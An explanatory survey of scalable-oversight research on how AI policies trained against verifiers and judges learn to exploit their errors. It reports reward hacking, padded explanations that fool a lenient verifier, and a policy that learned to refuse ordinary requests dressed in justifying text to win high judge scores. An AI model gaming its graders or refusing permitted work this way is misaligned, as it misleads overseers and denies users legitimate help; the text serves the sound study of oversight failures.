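# Adversarial dependence between a trained AI system and its verifier

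## The trained system, its verifier and three kinds of dependence

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to train AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes it as the problem of supplying accurate training supervision to increasingly powerful models. A verifier, which can be a person, a second AI model or a computer program, provides this supervision by scoring what the system produces. The verifier is often less capable than the system, so some schemes use an opposing AI to point out the system's mistakes.

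A system trained under such an arrangement may come to depend on it. It may score well because it has learned the verifier's blind spots or the habits of one opponent, or it may do good work only while something opposes it.

### Training on a verifier's score

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The system in training, which researchers call the policy because it is in effect a rule for turning inputs into outputs, receives a task and writes one or more answers. The verifier scores each answer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy, so the policy always learns from its own answers.

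The score can come from a program, a language model or people. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies programs that compare an answer with a known solution or run submitted code against tests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People are slow at scoring, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes training a "reward model" on people's feedback on some of the policy's outputs, then using that model to score the policy.

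Moya and colleagues write the loop in symbols. R(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to prompt x, and 0 if it rejects it. Training pushes up the average of R over the prompts and the policy's answers, which is the policy's acceptance rate. The ground truth, c(x, y), is 1 if the answer is correct, whatever the verifier's score. The training objective contains R but not c, so code that passes the available tests but fails on untested inputs gets the same reward as code that works.

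Moya and colleagues call such answers accepted errors. When reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls, the policy is reward hacking. Leike and colleagues reproduce an early example from Atari games, in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the actual game collapsed.

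### Why the verifier is weaker than the policy

None of this would matter much if the verifier were always right. It nearly always is in mathematics with a known final answer, and Kenton and colleagues note that anyone who has correct labels should train on them directly. The problem arises in tasks without labels, such as summarising very long documents or doing open-ended research. People use AI for such work because it is fast and can handle complexity, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) points out that the same speed and complexity make exhaustive inspection impossible.

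A developer who cannot yet vouch for a new policy also cannot vouch for an equally new and equally strong model used to check it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* notes that oversight matters most when we do not know whether we can trust any AI model at all. A person or an older, better understood model is therefore more likely to do the checking.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built their experiment to match that situation. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems in the data. The policy, a larger model, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers kept the reference answers out of training and used them only for measurement. In the runs without an opponent, the judge's scores kept rising after the policy's accuracy had begun to fall.

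There is reason to expect some of this even with a fairly good verifier. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, suppose a policy answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 25%. Now suppose training eliminates the rejected answers and increases the accepted ones proportionally, so that the total is again 100.

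About 86 answers in 100 are now correct, which is an improvement. But the verifier accepts all of the other 14, so its false-positive rate on this policy is 100%, even though the verifier itself hasn't changed. Selection alone can produce this result, without any intent to deceive. The example is mild because it assumes that training favours correct answers and accepted errors equally. If the errors are easier to produce, they can displace the correct answers.

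Two proposals from 2018 aim to help a weak verifier. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum debate in which two AI agents answer the same question and argue in short alternating statements until a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped this would draw out honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities, because lying should be harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. They left that claim to be tested by experiment, and a dishonest debater may be able to construct an argument whose flaw the honest one cannot find.

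The other proposal, recursive reward modelling, comes from Leike and colleagues. People first train an agent on tasks they can judge, then use that agent to help them judge a more capable one, and repeat the step. If the new system writes novels, for instance, earlier agents might summarise the plot and check the grammar for the person rating the book. Leike and colleagues wanted to reach domains too complex for people to evaluate unaided, and they assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

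### Three working definitions

"Adversarial dependence" describes a worry about all of these arrangements. The term is not established, and researchers more often write about reward hacking or about one model exploiting another. The worry has three forms, which can occur separately. The working definition of each form is based on the difference between two measurable numbers.

A trainee bookkeeper can depend in three ways on the auditor who checks the books. In fit to the verifier, the trainee learns that the auditor never opens receipts under £50 and gets careless with those, so the audits come back clean even though the books are wrong. In co-adaptation, the two spend a year improving against each other, until the trainee can handle every question this auditor tends to ask but cannot answer the different questions of an equally skilled auditor from another firm. In reliance on opposition,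 the trainee keeps the books correctly only in months with an audit and is sloppy the rest of the time. A flawless auditor would end the carelessness with small receipts but would not improve the books in months without an audit.

Fit to the verifier is the average verifier score minus ground-truth accuracy. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, as Moya and colleagues assume in their analysis, this gap is exactly the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. In the invented case above, the gap grows from 10 points to 14.

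Real verifiers also reject some correct answers. The gap is then accepted errors minus rejected correct answers, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. A judge that wrongly accepts 10 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10 has a gap of zero. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by tracking the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness, which drops when the judge makes either kind of mistake. A lenient verifier produces a gap even before training, so only the gap's growth during training counts as learned fit.

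In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. The rules were small enough for a program to compute the true score of every explanation, so the researchers could log both this score and the verifier's throughout. Against one lenient verifier, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier's score ended at 0.940. Hardly any task that needs scalable oversight has an exact score of this kind, so experimenters measure the gap between the two scores on substitute tasks that do, and to some extent they have to assume that the result carries over.

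Co-adaptation is a policy's performance against its training partner minus its performance against comparable partners it has not faced. The partner can be an opponent in a debate or a verifier that learns alongside the policy. Performance can be accuracy or win rate, as long as both terms use the same measure. The main difficulty is finding comparable partners. If a debater wins 80% of its rounds against its usual opponent and 50% against a new one, the new opponent may simply be better at debating. Comparable partners can come from other training runs, or from earlier and later stages of the same run. Testing against them is known as cross-play.

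Reliance on opposition is accuracy with an opponent minus accuracy without one. This difference matters in practice for debate, because Irving and colleagues meant the contest mainly for training. Once the system is in use, it can state its answer with no opponent to contradict it. A fair comparison must use the answer that the policy gives before its opponent speaks. Otherwise the difference also includes the ordinary benefit of criticism, as when a policy corrects a mistake that a critic (a model whose task is to find flaws) has pointed out.

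A policy can also depend on an opponent or verifier because it believes one is present. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions. So a perfectly accurate verifier can bring the fit measure to zero without changing the model's reliance on the verifier. With no grader present, the approval that steered the model is undefined, and we can't tell from its training record what it will do.

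In these experiments, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this tendency grew on some coding and alignment tasks during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. But the researchers varied what the model believed the grader rewarded, not whether it believed a grader was present, so the results are only indirect evidence for reliance on opposition.

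### The means and the incentive to exploit a helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the nonprofit research group FAR AI, gave an early and rather pessimistic view of how much dependence to expect. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI use helper models to train or check the main system. FAR AI argued that the main system tends to have the means and the incentive to exploit these helpers, and that the plans fail if it does. In most cases the main system is the policy and the helper is all or part of its verifier.

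The incentive comes from the training signal. If training maximises the score the helper gives, it rewards the main system for finding outputs that the helper overrates, even if nobody intended it to. The means depend on computing power and on what the main system can find out about the helper, which ranges from a rough idea of how it works, through the ability to query it, to full access to its code and parameters. The main system does not have to be clever, since a fairly simple optimisation process can find these outputs.

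The argument also depends on the helpers being vulnerable, and FAR AI could point to a decade of failed attempts to make image classifiers withstand deliberate attack. Its most striking evidence came from Go. FAR AI researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. This shows that a very strong system can still have a serious weakness. It doesn't measure co-adaptation, though, because the adversary was trained specifically to beat KataGo and so was not an ordinary unfamiliar opponent.

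FAR AI then rated five families of methods. It called the ratings subjective, and no experiment stands behind the individual cells.

| Method | Means to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate and recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
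| Imitation learning, which copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which an imitation-trained model improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, which test a model but do not train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive column matters most. Imitation learning does well on it because its objective is only to match the demonstrations, but it reaches only around human performance, which rules it out for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant to address. Auditing tools give the main system no direct incentive to fool them, but some indirect incentive arises if developers use the results to decide when to abort a training run or change its settings.

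FAR AI gave scalable oversight the same rating as plain reward models, although it exists to fix their weakness, because its methods guard against tricking the person but not against outputs that fool the person and the helpers together. The row is probably too coarse, since it groups the judge in a debate with the opponent, whose purpose is to expose attempts to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues later found less reward hacking with a critic than without one.

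In the online discussion of the post, one reader accepted that helpers are vulnerable but doubted that this matters much for training. The reader argued that when a policy finds a weakness in its reward model, it starts to produce odd outputs, people see them and rate them poorly, and the reward model learns from those ratings. The reward model has to be right only about what the current policy produces, not about every possible input. A fragile helper would therefore mainly increase the amount of human feedback needed. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so ordinary scaling should keep that amount manageable. The reader thought the same reasoning applies to debate and recursive oversight.

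That last step looks like the weak one, because the correction works only if people recognise the exploit when they see it, and scalable oversight is for work where they often cannot. The number of corrections needed could also be very large if each new exploit needs its own. FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that someone solves the robustness problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone solves it after that point, and a 35% chance that no one ever does.

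FAR AI later tested part of the reply. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models of up to 14 billion parameters by adding short strings of text to their inputs until they gave the wrong answer. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one of 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size.

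When Howe and colleagues trained the models on examples of the attacks, the larger ones learned robustness from fewer examples, consistent with the reply, but needed more computing power to do so. At every size studied, the attacker still gained when both sides doubled their computing power. That advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers think defence could win in the long run if the trend holds. Most of their targets were classifiers, and their attacks worked on one input at a time. A policy in training instead learns from the judge's scores across many tasks, and whatever fools the judge on one task can carry over to the rest.

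## How training against a fixed verifier teaches its errors

A policy can learn to exploit its verifier without any information about it. If the policy happens to make a mistake that the verifier overrates, the training algorithm can reinforce that mistake. Whether the mistake becomes more common depends on how often the policy already makes it and how its score compares with the scores of alternative outputs.

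### How a chance mistake becomes a habit

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation. The policy generates several answers to the same task, say eight, and the verifier scores each one. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose seven of the eight answers are decent and score 0.6 each. The eighth is worse, but it scores 1.0 because it contains something the verifier overrates. The average is 0.65, so the eighth answer has an advantage of 0.35 and the others have −0.05 each, and the update moves the policy towards the worst answer in the group.

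The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much training reinforces a behaviour. If a fraction π of the answers show the behaviour and their average advantage is Ā, each batch raises the behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) by κη · π · Ā, where κη is a constant of the training set-up. The advantage here is also divided by the spread of scores in the group. In the invented example, π · Ā is 0.33 when one answer in eight has the flaw, 0.50 when half do, 0.33 again at seven in eight, and zero when all do. So the flaw spreads slowly at first, then faster, and stops when no answers without it are left for comparison. If only one answer in 800 has the flaw, about 99 groups in 100 contain no example of it, and the policy learns nothing about it from those groups.

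Beam's developers found that the model's state before reinforcement learning helped predict its later alignment-relevant behaviours, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change how often these behaviours occurred. They predicted these changes better when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward. A verifier may therefore contain many errors that do not harm a particular policy, because that policy never produces the answers that trigger them.

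Errors that affect all answers equally do no harm either. If the verifier in the example took 0.3 off every score, the average would also drop by 0.3 and every advantage would stay the same. For this kind of training, the verifier has to rank the answers correctly, but the level of its scores hardly matters.

### Seven flawed verifiers and one exact score

The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues tests this account directly, with an exact score for every explanation. Each case is a request by a software agent, described by ten features such as the user's role, the destination of the data and any earlier violations. An ordered list of rules determines whether the request is allowed or blocked. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain the decision, and a good explanation cites the features that caused it and no others.

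The true score is the harmonic mean (F1) of an explanation's precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that matter to the decision. Recall is the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features' values.

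Suppose three features decide a case. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75 / 1.375, or about 0.55. The sufficiency verifier, one of the flawed verifiers, gives this explanation full marks because it checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision. An explanation that cites only two of the three features has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8, which makes it the better explanation. The sufficiency verifier still gives it less than full marks, because two features are not enough to fix the decision. If a policy is unsure which features matter, citing more of them can only help its score from this verifier.

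Arunkumar and colleagues built seven flawed verifiers, each with a fault in one part of the scoring. They trained the same starting model against each for 150 steps while the exact program recorded the true scores. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives results on held-out rule lists, with two figures where the researchers repeated the run with another random seed. Selection error measures how often the verifier ranks a pair of explanations in the wrong order.

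| Verifier | Its fault | Selection error | Average error in its scores | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves precision out of the score | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
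| Noisy | Misreads whether each feature is cited, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Stale | Uses a rule list with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training against the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led the policy to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the two sufficiency runs, but fell in training against the exact score. The first sufficiency run ended with a verifier score of 0.940 and a true score of 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer, so a developer who watched only their length would have missed the change.

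Under the outcome-only verifier, the policy learned almost nothing. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight answers in a group got the same score and no answer had an advantage. The true score drifted slightly, to 0.714, while the verifier's score stayed at its maximum. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the run was perfect.

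Noise had a third effect, which Arunkumar and colleagues call dilution. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, the verifier misread at least one in about 80% of explanations. But the policy did not learn to exploit any particular error, and its explanations ended up better than the verifier's scores suggested. At a 5% error rate the true score still rose to 0.821, and at 30% it fell to 0.641. The result depended on stable training. In an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the true score at 15% noise fell to 0.083.

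The other three verifiers did little or no harm. Late in training, the stale one scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, yet the policy did about as well as with the exact score. The language-model judge resembles the verifiers that developers use. At the start of training it gave the policy's explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit this. But the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the run ended at 0.865, level with training against the exact verifier. This was a single run, and the judge only had to pick out the cited features. In Google DeepMind's debate study, training against a judge alone did end in reward hacking.

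### Auditing the verifier before training

Selection error explains most of this pattern, and developers can measure it before any training. It is the share of pairs of explanations with different true scores in which the verifier scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. To measure it, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality for 60 cases. Some cited exactly the right features, some only half of them, and some all ten features, while others gave no reasons, irrelevant reasons or the wrong decision. A perfect ranking gives a selection error of 0 and random guessing gives 0.5, which is close to the outcome-only verifier's result.

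The audit also records whether the verifier is optimistic, meaning its scores are too high on average, or pessimistic, meaning they are too low. The direction of the error can matter more than its size. The policy exploited the recall-only verifier, whose scores were only 0.052 too high on average, while the stale verifier's scores were 0.083 too low and did no harm. If a verifier overrates a bad answer that the policy can produce, training can push the policy toward that answer, whereas underrating a good answer wastes part of the training signal but does not reward any particular fault.

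Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the relation as damage ≈ β · s · u. Damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact score, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the answers in a group got different scores. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same selection error did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was optimistic. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a predicted loss of 0.207, close to the actual loss of 0.204. For the outcome-only run, the formula predicts less than half of the actual loss.

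The 2.3 figure applies per update that changes the policy. In the table, the noisy and sufficiency verifiers have nearly the same selection error and did nearly the same total harm to the policy. The noisy verifier took more updates to do it, because all 150 of its steps changed the policy, compared with a little over half for the sufficiency verifier. In practice, the noisy verifier's own low scores would alert a developer, while the sufficiency verifier reported near-perfect results. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result on the direction of errors. In that experiment, by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics, randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a policy can learn to pad its answers, which works every time, but cannot learn to produce errors that a verifier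 accepts at random.

The formula was fitted to the first set of runs after the fact, because the researchers audited the verifiers on the training cases only once those runs had finished. They expected padding before the first sufficiency run but did not make a dated record of that prediction. For a stronger test, they rebuilt the experiment in different software, added a second base model, and registered their predictions in advance. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all 10 of the new runs, by more than two standard errors in 7 of them. The stale and coarse verifiers were again harmless.

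The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the first experiment and lay between 0.017 and 0.096 in the second. None of the explanations tested, such as the number of trainable parameters or the numerical precision, accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of misranking, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty range is 1.0 to 10.5. As predicted, a weak starting model barely changed under the sufficiency verifier, while the same model with better initial training lost 0.087, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit an error.

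These results all come from models of about 4 billion parameters on one kind of task. When the researchers tested the padding model on real access-control policies it had never seen, it still cited nearly every feature. It also got the highest F1 of any model they compared, although the differences were within the margin of error. This was because citing everything lowers F1 less when more of the features matter, so even an exact score can reward padding on a different set of cases.

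A more basic difficulty for scalable oversight is that the audit can only find errors that its test answers trigger, and the quality of those answers must already be known. It caught the padding problem because somebody had thought to include padded explanations. Training produces far more answers than any auditor will write, and some will be of a kind that nobody expected.

### When an exploit also fools other judges

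Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found an exploit of this kind in general instruction-following. This task has no exact score, so they treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores it gave answers, from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and evaluated those policies with the gold-standard judge.

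The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who in 2023 treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained policies against other reward models that imitated it. The imitation's score kept rising after the original model's score had begun to fall, a pattern that became known as reward-model overoptimisation.

Liu and colleagues saw the same thing with judges that gave a mark immediately. Most of the policies eventually earned the top mark from the judge used to train them while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also failed to prevent it, as did a list of marking criteria that the gold-standard judge had written for each task.

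Judges that reasoned in writing before they gave a mark only seemed to solve the problem. The policies' scores from both the training judge and the gold-standard judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, roughly as one would expect of a rare behaviour with a large advantage. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to decline ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that made it look justified. It did so in all 100 examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge still missed the trick after they rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

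Measuring each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge would not have revealed these problems, because agreement was measured on a fixed collection of ordinary answers, not on the answers that training eventually produced. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Policies trained on the non-reasoning judge came to score poorly with the gold-standard judge, while policies trained on the reasoning judge came to score well with it by giving worthless answers.

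The policies' success against the gold-standard judge is weaker evidence than it seems that they exploited a weakness many verifiers share. The reasoning judges had learned from written examples of the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, so they could have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, the resulting policies no longer did well with the gold-standard judge. The exploit therefore probably carried over at least partly because the reasoning judges had learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses.

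A third judge, GPT-4.1, provides better evidence. It had no part in the training. It judged the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different tasks, and chose between two answers instead of scoring one. In creative writing, it still preferred the Llama policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it preferred them only 39% of the time. A policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86% on those prompts, and it also relied on text aimed at the judge.

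The two judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, seem to share a real weakness, though other judges may not have it. OpenAI made both, so they may have faults in common that another company's model lacks. Both are also 2025 models, and newer ones may well catch this particular trick. The two policies that started from other base models did not reach the same level, which suggests that an effective exploit also has to be one the policy can find.

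A shared weakness also makes fit to the verifier harder to measure. Without an exact score, a developer might use a second judge in place of the ground truth and look for disagreement. In this case the two judges would have agreed, so the measured gap would have been small even though the answers were useless. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers, which worked because anyone can recognise an unjustified refusal. People might not recognise an equally effective trick in a long technical argument.

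### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

A modern policy usually trains against more than one verifier. These may include test suites for code, answer checkers for mathematics and several language-model judges, each with its own errors. Learning every exploit separately would be slow, but a policy could instead learn to work out what the verifier rewards in each new setting and then produce it. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage this strategy, because it earns a high reward under almost any scoring rule.

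In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed total amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

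Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates in one environment, so an exploit that works only there can benefit from all of them. If the developer instead spreads the updates evenly over 100 environments, each local exploit can benefit from only 10, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 1,000. The policy may therefore learn the general strategy instead of the local exploits, even if that strategy starts out rarer or receives less reward each time. This simplified calculation overstates the general strategy's advantage because it assumes that what the policy learns in one environment carries over fully to the rest.

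*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking could dominate by the end even if it was rare at the start, but the rarer it was, the more variety this took. When starting frequency and variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separated the cases where reward-seeking dominated from those where it didn't.

This doesn't mean that narrow training is safer. Variety also helps a model learn arithmetic and careful reasoning, because these carry over between environments too, and developers use varied training to get such general skills. Whether training favours an honest general strategy or a reward-seeking one depends on the verifiers. Both earn the same reward where the verifiers are accurate, but the reward-seeking strategy earns more where they are too generous. A hundred environments whose verifiers each make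 a few errors of this kind could therefore favour reward-seeking overall, even if no single error was worth learning on its own.

The experiments so far do not isolate the effect of variety in training environments. Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a single o3 training run, and the later stages had more training of every kind. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and found no such effect. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in more than one way, so the null result does not refute the original finding. It does suggest that this type of reinforcement learning can leave a model without a measurable tendency to seek reward. A direct test would train copies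 of one model on few or many environments, using the same amount of computation for each, and then measure their reward-seeking.

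## Recursive evaluation and errors shared between levels

A fixed verifier keeps its errors however capable the policy becomes. Recursive reward modelling is meant to improve the verifier as training goes on by having systems trained earlier help the human evaluator. How well this works depends largely on whether the helpers make different mistakes from the systems they help to check.

### How each level trains the next

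Leike and colleagues describe a sequence of agents. A person rates the first agent's work without help, and those ratings are used to train its reward model. The person cannot judge the second agent's work alone, so the first agent helps, for instance by summarising large amounts of data or solving a sub-problem. The person still gives the ratings, which are used to train a new reward model. The second agent then helps the person rate the third.

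Suppose the second agent has to run experiments and write a research paper. The first agent could check that the experiments were sound and that the paper reports them accurately. At each further level, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and trusts the agents with the rest.

The list of checks has to be complete, because training can push any aspect of the paper that nobody assesses in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger ones in its successor. If training could keep the errors within bounds at every level, the case for trusting the last agent would resemble a proof by induction, in which the first agent is sound and each sound agent produces a sound successor. They also note that the agents might share parameters or even be copies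 of one model. That would be convenient, but copies are the agents most likely to make the same mistakes.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large-scale version that OpenAI ran on whole novels. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. People compared pairs of summaries at each level, and a reward model learned from their choices. Above the lowest level, people judged each summary against the summaries it condensed, not against the book. Having them read the books would have made each comparison over 50 times as expensive.

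The same shortcut let mistakes go undetected. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's "hand" for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A person evaluating the next level up, who sees that summary but not the passage, would have no reason to mark down a text that repeated the mistake.

Whole-book summaries were rated well below the summaries from any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. Training on all the levels did no better than training on only the opening passages and the first summary made from them. One possible reason is that every change to the model at a low level changes the inputs to the levels above, so the inputs at higher levels always differ slightly from those used in training.

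### When more levels help

Suppose a chain has five levels and each errs on 5% of cases, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If every level has to be right, as in the book summaries, adding levels makes the chain less reliable.

Extra levels protect against false claims when they all examine the same claim and any of them can reject it. If five levels each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, a false claim gets past all of them only about once in three million cases.

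If all five levels fail on the same 5% of cases, a false claim of that kind gets past every level, and adding a sixth level that fails on the same cases would not help. Yet the chance of an error somewhere in the chain is only 5%, compared with 23% if the levels failed independently, so the chain looks more reliable on ordinary cases. Training can also lead the policy to give more answers of the kind that every level misjudges.

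People seem to catch each other's mistakes. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions. Other participants read two of the answers and gave their own verdict, and others again read two of those verdicts. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and then 93.8% over three levels of critique. Much of this gain comes from having more people, since a majority vote among original answers, with about the same total effort, got 85.9%. The three levels beat the vote by about five of the 64 questions.

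The gains were less consistent when people judged AI output on harder questions. On difficult mathematics, participants scored 43.8% alone and 68.8% after reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 63.3%. Reading critiques written by the model raised participants' score only to 70.3%, and a further level of critique lowered it to 65.6%.

Models checking their own work did much worse. Wen and colleagues took questions that a model usually got wrong and separated the cases by whether the two answers under review were right. When both were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B as critic reached the right answer 1.1% of the time at first and 1.3% at the third level. Gemma 2 9B fell from 13.6% to 2.7%, probably in part because the questions still answered wrongly by the third level were the hardest. These results are close to what a fully shared blind spot would produce.

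Screening for errors at each level can make a longer chain worthwhile. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a series of Qwen3 models on chess puzzles, with each model learning from moves its predecessor chose. The last and largest model solved 39.1% of test puzzles, hardly better than the 38.1% it reached by learning directly from the smallest. The researchers then added a filter, a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether its move is correct. With the filter at every level, the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for a single filtered step. The filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the improvement relied on some ground truth. The models also learned by copying labels rather than by maximising a verifier's score, so the experiment is analogous to recursive reward modelling but does not test it.

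### How much do different models' errors overlap?

Using different models at each level should help, but different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models' errors on multiple-choice questions, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance given each model's accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Since each level of a recursive scheme is meant to be more capable than the last, the overlap may grow towards the top of the chain.

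*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much information a panel of judges loses when their errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel provides about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

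All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges. These figures may somewhat overstate the problem, because the "right" label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors could be defensible readings. On two other datasets, the panel was more accurate but still equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent judges.

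### A policy that trains on its own verdicts

None of these measurements involved a policy that was rewarded for finding the overlap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied the simplest such case, in which one model was both policy and judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions, then judged each answer without seeing the solution. When it accepted one answer and rejected another to the same question, the training algorithm made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After two rounds with each of three random seeds, Zhou compared the final answers with the known solutions, which played no part in training.

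On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The newly accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but contained wrong arithmetic.

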